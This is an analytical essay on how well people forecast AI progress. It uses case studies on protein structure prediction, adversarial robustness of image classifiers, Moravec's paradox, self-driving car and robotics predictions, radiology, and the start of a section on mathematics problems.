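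Newer systems have made some progress on these tasks. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery sister company, published a report on its IsoDDE system. According to Clinical Laboratory International, IsoDDE substantially outperforms AlphaFold 3 (2024) on antibodies and on how molecules bind. Outeiral accepts that the gains on some of the hardest cases are real but sees no step change. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 contest, including for antibody complexes, by running several prediction programs and selecting the best candidate. A team can place first without its predictions being close to the measured structures.

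### How much a flat trend says

A straight-line forecast for protein structure depends heavily on the year it is made. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) read AlQuraishi's graph as showing the best free-modelling score rising from about 40 in 2016 to 58 in 2018. AlQuraishi put this gain at 1.8 times the average gain in the previous two contests, and about equal to the gain from 2014 to 2016. Together, these figures imply scores of roughly 20 in 2012 and 22 in 2014.

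The latest gain in 2014 was 2 points. At that rate, reaching a score of 85 would have taken more than 30 further contests, or over sixty years. The same calculation gave five years in 2016, or nine using the average of the last two gains, and three years in 2018. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the talk of decades may also have come from people who had last looked at the scores in 2014, when it was a reasonable conclusion.

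CASP's score measured performance accurately throughout, and the methods of 2010 were hardly better on new shapes than those of 2002. But the score didn't reflect the growth of sequence databases, or how close statisticians were to separating direct from indirect links, until these advances produced usable contacts. A forecaster could have tracked both separately, as Dill and MacCallum did informally in 2012. This is easier to recommend in hindsight, though, because contact prediction had already seemed promising for most of two decades without working.

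A recent experiment shows how much the accumulated data matter. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose coding agents could predict structures from the 2024 contest without any specialised neural network. The best agent's average score was 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without them.

The trend also did not account for DeepMind's arrival. Without AlphaFold, the best score in 2018 would have been about 50, since the second-placed group improved at the average rate of 10 points per contest. At that rate, the field would have reached a score of 85 in about 2025. By this estimate, DeepMind brought the date forward by around five years. King's forecast would still have been about right without DeepMind.

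AlQuraishi counted about ten people on DeepMind's team in 2018, against perhaps a few hundred academics, so DeepMind's advantage did not come mainly from numbers. The academics kept their methods secret between contests and so learned from each other only every two years. He thought that two of the leading groups might have rivalled AlphaFold if they had combined their work. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to its ideas and half to engineering. Computing power also explains less of the success than it did in Go. Outeiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices, excluding salaries and failed attempts.

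The contest helped attract this effort. Moult says DeepMind chose the problem because both DeepMind and others could clearly see whether it had succeeded. A clear measure of success is also one of Hassabis's criteria for choosing a problem. An excellent metric can therefore make a problem more tractable even while scores are flat, because a newcomer with a better method can quickly prove that it is better.

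Some of the scores are flat again. CASP's announcement of its 2026 contest describes a "performance plateau" in the 2024 results. Predictions for most single proteins have little room left to improve. For antibodies and RNA, the field is about where free modelling was before 2014, with a reliable score but no method that works consistently. Outeiral blames the reliance on evolutionary signals. Others blame a lack of data, since the Protein Data Bank has grown only from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000, and many of the new ones are near-copies of old ones. If data is the main obstacle, progress will depend on how fast laboratories can measure new structures, but if it is the reliance on evolutionary signals, a new method could end the plateau as abruptly as contact prediction ended the last one.

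## Adversarial robustness: a problem that looked small and stayed open

Adversarial robustness, or resistance to small input changes designed to cause errors, is still an unsolved problem, though it looked much smaller than protein folding. Researchers have written thousands of papers about it, and it has a clear score, like the one that let DeepMind quickly prove that its protein predictions were better. Thirteen years after researchers reported that deep neural networks were vulnerable to such changes, the best classifiers still fail on about a quarter of the pictures in the standard test, each only 32 pixels wide.

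### The finding and the standard test

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change people can hardly see can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The team found such changes by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one network's training. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

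The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three brightness values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly both in their original form and after any allowed change. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly has a robust accuracy of 0%.

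The aim of training a robust classifier can be written as:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here x is a picture with its brightness values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, y is the correct label, and δ is the change to the picture. The network f has adjustable parameters θ. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. This objective minimises the average loss on the worst version of each picture that the limit allows, rather than on the pictures themselves, as ordinary training does.

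Nobody can check every allowed change, so adversarial training approximates the worst one. For each picture, a program searches for a harmful change, and training then adjusts the network's parameters so that it labels the altered picture correctly. The search is then repeated on the updated network, and this cycle continues throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step search, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

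### Why it looked easy

People usually label the altered pictures correctly without effort, so at least one visual system can do the task. The change is tiny, and the network labeled the original correctly. So it was natural to see the weakness as a small defect in a system that otherwise worked well, and to expect some adjustment to fix it.

Early defences seemed to work. In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that a technique called defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The next year Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that it gave little protection against stronger attacks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues were more careful in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that made adversarial training the standard defence. They claimed resistance only to changes within a stated limit,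 but believed this was an important step towards fully resistant networks.

These were claims about methods, and few researchers seem to have said when they expected a solution, so there is little evidence that the whole field thought the problem was easy. By 2019 leading specialists did not think so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors included Papernot and Madry, called the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large". Even where a classifier was more accurate than people on ordinary inputs, an attacker could often reduce it to random guessing.

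### Defences that failed and scores that held up

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a list of more than 3,000 papers on the topic, but say it is often unclear which defences work and which only seem to. They started the RobustBench leaderboard in 2020 to find out. It tests each entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers the entry's score if someone finds a more effective attack. It accepts only the kinds of defence that standard attacks can measure fairly reliably.

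Several published defences had very low robust accuracy. Two from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 scored 0.28% and 0.26%, and a third fell to 7.4%. These results are better evidence of misjudgment than general remarks about the future, because authors and reviewers had accepted that specific defences worked when they did not. The results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the field, because the leaderboard covers only a small, selected part of it.

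Some later failures were harder to spot. They involved additions to networks that were already fairly robust:

| Addition | Score without it | Score with it, standard test | Score with it, strongest known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 2024, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, 2024, on the record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

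In all three cases the addition seemed to help, but under the strongest known test each network scored lower with the addition than without it. The first network's apparent score would have beaten the record at the time by almost five points. Corrections like these can spread slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the third network as the most robust, at 75.28%.

The same attack can also be much weaker in one software library than in another, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. A researcher who happens to use the weaker version will overestimate a defence's robustness.

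The scores that have survived retesting rose slowly:

| Published | Best robust accuracy | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | None |
| Mid-2019 | 54.92% | Yes |
| Late 2019 | 59.53% | Yes |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Yes |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Yes |
| Mid-2023 | 70.69% | 50 million, generated by AI |
| Mid-2024 | 73.71% | 300 million, generated by AI |

The record rose by about 15 points between 2018 and the end of 2019. It rose by about 14 more over the next four and a half years, somewhat more slowly than the 2021 forecasters had expected. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still uses adversarial training. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more images, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call "grind" than to insight.

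*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first on the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured 74.97% for a network of a different design, which RobustBench had not listed by April 2026. If retesting confirms that result, it improves the record by little more than one point.

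### Being right about every allowed change

Each of a picture's 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values within the limit, so a single picture has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions. As with Go, this number alone is a poor guide to difficulty. But a Go program can ignore most moves once it has found a good one, whereas a classifier has to be right about every allowed version.

Suppose a classifier is wrong about one in a million altered versions of each picture. Someone who tests it with random changes will almost never see a mistake, but an attacker who searches for mistakes may well find one, and the picture then counts as a failure. A classifier can therefore be right about almost every version and still score zero on adversarial robustness.

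This also makes success hard to confirm. One altered picture is enough to expose a failure, but surviving every known attack does not prove that a defence works. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because there may be a stronger attack that nobody has tried. Robustness thus has a precise metric, but success cannot be checked the way a mathematical proof can. Some defences do come with a mathematical guarantee, but their accuracy can be low. One network on RobustBench has a guarantee covering 32.24% of the pictures, and labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

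Attackers can also study a published defence and choose an attack to defeat it. Protein structure prediction has no such adversary, so a method that works this year will probably work next year. Superhuman Go programs were also vulnerable. They lost to specially trained opponents whose odd style of play human amateurs could beat.

### How large the flaw was

Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation for why harmful changes are so easy to find. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each brightness value. They adjusted many samples of random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that each showed, say, a cat, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the estimation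 method.

The network's idea of a cat therefore includes a vast range of images that no person would call a cat, and these images fill so much of the space that a picture of a dog is never far from one. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the images of a class form an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space with D. The average squared distance from a random point to its surface is about:

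(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. This calculation supports the general idea but does not fully explain adversarial examples. Changing each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves it a squared distance of only about 3, which is usually too little to reach even the nearer ellipsoid. The model also starts from random points, whereas the real problem starts from photographs.

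More direct evidence comes from 18 real networks, among which those with fewer dimensions per class tended to be more robust. This correlation does not show that reducing the number of dimensions would fix the problem. Even the most robust networks still had far more dimensions per class than the 10 to 20 of real photographs. If this account is right, tiny changes to a picture exposed a substantial flaw in the network, and people who judged the problem by the size of the change were using the wrong measure.

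### Whether more computing would solve it

AlphaGo's success suggests that progress may also have been slow because nobody spent enough. The record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, while a small language model from 2023 took about 4 × 10²² by the method Bartoldson and colleagues use. No large company needs a classifier for 32-pixel pictures, so researchers may have written thousands of papers on the test without ever having a budget like DeepMind's.

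Bartoldson and colleagues studied this by training networks of many sizes on different numbers of generated pictures. For pictures of ideal quality, their formula for the loss is:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is now the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same, so the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

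That estimate extends the curve to hundreds of millions of times the compute of the largest training run, so the exact figure means little. It also assumes the methods of 2024, and a better method could make it as irrelevant as the early forecasts for MATH. But the estimate is still good evidence that more compute alone would not have solved the problem. The formula behind it correctly predicted the results of networks that the researchers had not used to fit it, and it helped them choose a more efficient network and dataset, with which they set the record.

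Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so a company that expects few attacks has less incentive to invest in robustness. The record network mislabels 6.3% of unaltered pictures, while Bunzel gives the best ordinary classifier's error rate as 0.5%. On average, the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's survey are 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary one. Part of this gap reflects older or smaller designs, but it is still 7.6 points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

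### Whether the score measured the wrong thing

Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the 8/255 limit sometimes change a picture's correct label, which the limit was meant to prevent. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered test pictures that the record network had misclassified. The three people labelled about 64% correctly on average. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few of the four labellers had recognised the original object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

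If people would correctly label every picture the network got right, they would average about 90% on the whole test. On this estimate, a perfect score is impossible, and a classifier that labels pictures exactly as people do would still appear to fail about one time in ten. However, the study tested only three people, all from the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, so people might score lower against changes designed to fool people.

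Invalid pictures explain only part of the low scores, and they don't explain the gap between people and the network. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and people's estimated score rises from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. This flaw in the metric did make the problem look further from solved than it was.

Others object that the test is too narrow. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to small changes a "toy" problem, since real attackers need not keep their changes small. They consider it necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Bartoldson's invalid pictures suggest that a perfect score is not strictly necessary either, although a classifier that scores well below humans still needs improvement. Rando and colleagues still defend working on such problems,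 because researchers can measure progress and compare methods. They add that a field that cannot solve a carefully defined problem has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

There is also evidence that a higher robustness score does not make a classifier categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust classifiers trained on larger pictures and generated 1,008 images, each of which two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images generated to make it disagree with another, but the design partly guarantees this result. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one agrees with any given person, so their average agreement must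 be 50%.

A better test comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. On the same set, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for pairs of people. The classifiers had learned something about human categories but fell well short of human agreement, at least on images chosen to be difficult.

Training against small changes can make a classifier worse at handling other changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog added, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which helps on average across the kinds of damage in that test set.

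These findings are good reasons not to treat the CIFAR-10 score as a measure of robustness in general, but they are a weaker explanation of why the problem stayed open. Even with an exactly defined score and more than 3,000 papers, researchers have not reached the level that people probably would. If the only trouble had been a badly chosen target, they should have been able to reach it and then discover that it was not what they wanted.

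The metric may also have held the field back by leading researchers to train models against small changes when the solution required a different approach to vision. Salvatore and colleagues' results fit this possibility, but nobody has shown that another target would have produced faster progress. The lack of reliable tests probably slowed progress too, since for years researchers could not tell which defences were worth building on. But it cannot be the whole explanation either, because the record rose by only about eight points in the four years after RobustBench began.

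## Using human difficulty to predict machine difficulty

People easily recognise adversarially altered pictures, which is one reason the robustness problem looked small. That inference relies on a common rule of thumb that the easier people find a task, the sooner machines will manage it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed nearly the reverse, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a typical example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out objects until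 the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for up to a billion years, and natural selection has made the human brain so good at both that people do not notice the work involved. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. That makes it feel hard, but Moravec thought it was not hard in itself.

### Claims from the 1950s and 1960s

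Many founders of AI began with tasks that people find hard. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would also capture the core of human thought.

Herbert Simon made his chess forecast, which took forty years to come true instead of ten, in a 1957 talk that he published with Allen Newell the next year. He also predicted that within those ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics found beautiful. A fair date for the theorem is 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, although people had proposed the conjecture. The music forecast is hard to score because critics don't agree on what is beautiful.

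Vision was expected to be easier for machines than chess. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a project in which summer workers would build "a significant part of a visual system". They would start with balls and bricks on plain backgrounds, and Papert hoped they would move on to objects such as tools and cups in August. This was more modest than the popular story, in which Marvin Minsky told a student to solve vision over the summer. Programs became good at recognising objects in ordinary photographs only around 2012. If that is the right test, which the plan did not strictly promise, vision took more than two hundred times as long as Papert planned, while chess took four times as long as Simon forecast.

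These two cases fit Moravec's paradox, but some of Simon's contemporaries had seen the pattern long before 1988. Simon himself expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work. Claude Shannon said in 1961 that computers found long calculations easy, and pattern recognition, judgment and insight unusually difficult. He suspected that machines for recognising patterns or translating languages would need a new design, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together. This fairly describes today's neural networks. Shannon was less accurate about timing. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb, and nothing spectacular in that time from simulated nerve cells. He was right about simulated nerve cells, but rule-based programs also disappointed people in the 1970s.

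The statistician I. J. Good used an evolutionary argument in 1962 and reached a very different forecast from Moravec's. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times more, and one equivalent to a young Newton only slightly more than that. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. Good and Moravec agreed that most of the evolution behind human intelligence happened before humans appeared. Good assumed that engineers would have to reproduce the earlier stages first, whereas Moravec thought they could build the reasoning without them. Moravec was closer to what happened, since computers now do research mathematics but still can't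 move about as well as a lizard. However, computers learned much of their mathematics from text that people wrote, so they may have relied indirectly on some of the abilities that evolved earlier.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus instead sorted tasks by how far they could be reduced to explicit rules. He judged that programs could handle simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, could only partly handle complex formal tasks such as chess, and could not handle tasks that depend on context, such as understanding everyday language or recognising varied patterns.

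Dreyfus's correct judgments were about the methods of the time. In a 1965 report, he argued that work on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition had all followed the same pattern of quick early success and then little progress. A year later a US advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the government stopped funding the work. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had accepted that general intelligence was much further away than they had thought. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing, but after reading it he judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

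Dreyfus was most clearly wrong about chess. He thought that strong players first sense which part of the board matters and only then calculate moves, and he doubted that calculation alone could match them. Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by calculating. His predictions about language and pattern recognition are harder to judge. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", and digital computers now do both. But Muehlhauser points out that elsewhere in the report Dreyfus makes clear he means computers programmed with explicit rules, which is not how modern neural networks work. On that narrower reading, he was right. Even so, like David Levy on Go, he was much better at seeing why existing methods would fail than at allowing that different ones might work.

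Dreyfus also attacked the way researchers measured progress, writing that by their standards the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon. This mistake is now known as the first-step fallacy, the belief that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes blamed it for much of the field's past optimism, because researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into a combinatorial explosion. For example, if a planning program has ten options at every step, it has 100,000 sequences to check for a five-step plan but 10²⁰ for a twenty-step plan. At a million sequences a second, someone who saw it finish the short plan in a tenth of a second would have no reason to expect the long one to take about three million years.

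Yet some first steps do lead to the goal. Deep Blue used the same basic method as the chess programs of the 1950s, on far faster hardware. Calling an early success a first step therefore does little to show whether the problem is tractable. It is more useful to ask how much more computation the method needs as the task becomes more realistic, which researchers can often measure by trying slightly larger versions.

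### Driving, and a record kept since 2018

Most adults can learn to drive, and self-driving cars did well in demonstrations years before companies could offer them to the public. Around 2017, car and technology executives made many confident forecasts about self-driving cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty of them, eighteen of which were due by the end of 2025. By Brooks's count, none of the eighteen had come true.

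Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is an unusually good source because he made dated predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list about cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has scored it every January since. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, that others would not happen before a certain year, and that others would not happen before 2050. In mid-2026 he scored several predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and counted 19 still open. The table shows a selection.

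| Event | Brooks's 2018 date | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new "big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not achieved, in Brooks's view |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | Not before 2032 | In San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
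| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aiming for ten cities in 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robot that carries parcels from a van into a house, in use | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
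| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Not achieved |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist. The record is good, but less impressive than the number of correct predictions suggests. A "not before" prediction comes true whenever nothing happens, so someone who expected no progress would have got all of them right. Such a prediction shows skill only if the event follows fairly soon after the date. Shortly before 2027, electric cars had less than a third of the predicted share, so "not before 2027" was correct but gave little idea of when they would reach it. Predictions that something would happen are riskier, and Brooks did worse on those. Even his best-known success is debatable, because he predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models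 are deep neural networks.

Brooks's largest possible error is about driverless taxis. By 2024, Waymo, Google's sister company, was running a service that looked like the one he had said would not exist before 2032. He does not count it as driverless, because people at a remote centre help the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the requests backed up and some cars blocked the streets. Brooks had also stood in front of a Waymo that repeatedly tried to squeeze past a lorry with a long load sticking out over its tailgate. Such cases support his view that the cars don't fully drive themselves, which is what companies were promising in 2018. But he accepts cars with remote helpers when scoring his 50-city prediction, where the looser definition doesn't hurt his score. An independent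 judge would probably use one definition for both predictions, and might well call the 2032 one wrong.

Brooks uses human difficulty as evidence. In his comments on household robots, he notes that a child of three or four can cross a cluttered room and a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's work, while robots can do neither reliably. But much of his accuracy comes from estimating separately how fast ideas, publicity and large-scale use spread. He argues that other forecasters confuse the three. A laboratory can demonstrate a self-driving car or a robot many years before a company can sell it in every city, whether or not people find the task easy.

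### Reading a scan and doing a radiologist's job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year.

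Neither version of the human-difficulty rule clearly predicts how hard reading scans would be for machines. People take years to learn it, so it would be hard for machines under the ordinary rule and easy under Moravec's. But it is also a visual task, and Moravec thought seeing would be very hard for machines.

Hinton's forecast was partly right about reading images. In *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 80,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual two readers, with 44% less reading work. But breast screening is a narrow task that uses a standard kind of image, and Mousa describes programs that did well in tests but worse on scans from other hospitals.

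As a forecast about the job, it was wrong. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, supervise staff and carry out procedures. If a job consists of several tasks that a machine must all perform, its date is that of the slowest one:

Date for the job = max(date for task 1, date for task 2, …)

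A correct forecast of when machines will do one task gives only the earliest date at which they could do the whole job. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. But his advice had been about whether to train people for the whole job.

### Robots in late 2026

Moravec's paradox has held up longest in robotics. In 1978, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reportedly said household robots were anywhere from 5 to 500 years away. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid robots had still not demonstrated any practical work.

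That November Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a 96% success rate, but *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts or the time they took. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true rate could be as low as 80%. If 96% is the rate for each bracket, the chance of handling 50 in a row without a mistake is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%.

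General-purpose language models have also learned to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Its results were very uneven:

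- It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor.
- Loading a dishwasher was beyond every model. In 90 attempts between them, only five dishes ended up in the rack.
- No model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine, an easier task than the folding that Grace's respondents had expected by about 2021.

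People find loading a washing machine easier than most of the tasks Astra mastered, so the pattern fits Moravec's paradox. But the test was a simulation with one kind of hand, and another hand design might handle cloth better.

Robot progress sped up sharply during 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, and then to 43% in the next three months. Tasks that need precision showed no measurable progress in that year, then improved a great deal. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

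Part of the change came from outside robotics. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how OpenAI released the first Astra model in September with demonstrations of office work and 3D modelling on a computer. Within about a week, an employee had it using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Forecasters who treated movement as a separate, ancient skill had little reason to expect it to improve along with computer use. Shortly before this, Brooks had scored his predictions about care and delivery robots as correct 18 months early because he saw no progress. He will probably still be right, since only robots in regular use by the end of 2027 would prove him wrong, but the reason he gave is now weaker.

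### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and compare the ratings. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that researchers instead consider the tasks that interest them. Playing noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, so nobody discusses it. Predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script is hard for both, so few serious researchers try. The tasks researchers do consider are mostly easy for one and hard for the other, such as football, which is easy for people, and searching the web, which is easy for machines.

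A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 100 tasks, suppose that 40 are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then:

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

In this sample, human difficulty predicts machine difficulty well. But if researchers discuss only the 20 mismatches, where the correlation is −1, the paradox looks like a general rule. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that people forget the cases that turned out as they expected. It gives protein folding as an example of a task that is hard for both humans and machines, which shows how quickly such ratings go out of date.

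The paradox fails as a forecast even if someone choosing a research problem only needs to rank the interesting tasks. When machines learn to do something that people find easy, researchers stop citing it as an example, so the remaining examples are always tasks that machines can't do yet. Narayanan's best case is vision, which was a standard example until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but the paradox didn't indicate when they would start to work.

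Machines became good at recognising objects about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. The evolutionary explanation implies the opposite order, because language is far younger than sight. Narayanan adds that the reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings such as stacking blocks and failed on real problems because they lacked common sense.

Narayanan prefers to ask whether a task belongs to a closed domain, with fixed rules and quick, reliable feedback, or an open one such as law. This distinction explains why AI progressed faster in chess and mathematics than in legal reasoning, but it explains less about robots. Artificial Analysis's laundry task had an exact success criterion, that every piece must be in the drum, and the models could practise it in simulation, yet none got a single piece in. In the same essay, Narayanan warned that Moravec's paradox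 was giving people false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough might come at any time. The benchmark scores began to climb eight months after the essay.

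## Mathematics: experts' difficulty ratings and the problems AI solved

Mathematics has the fixed rules and reliable feedback that Narayanan associates with fast progress, and AI solved hundreds of its open problems in 2026. It also allows a closer check on expert judgment than robotics or vision does, because mathematicians recorded how hard or important they thought particular problems were before AI systems attempted them.

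### Hilbert's ranking of three problems

Around 1920 David Hilbert, then the most influential mathematician in Germany, predicted to an audience at Göttingen when three problems in number theory would be solved. The first was the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The second was Fermat's last theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The third was to show that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

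| Problem | Hilbert's expectation | Year of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Within his own lifetime | 2026 |
| Fermat's last theorem | Perhaps within his youngest listeners' lifetimes | 1994 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Not while anyone present was alive | 1930 |

The order of the three problems was exactly reversed. A random ranking would do this one time in six, so this is weak evidence about mathematicians in general.

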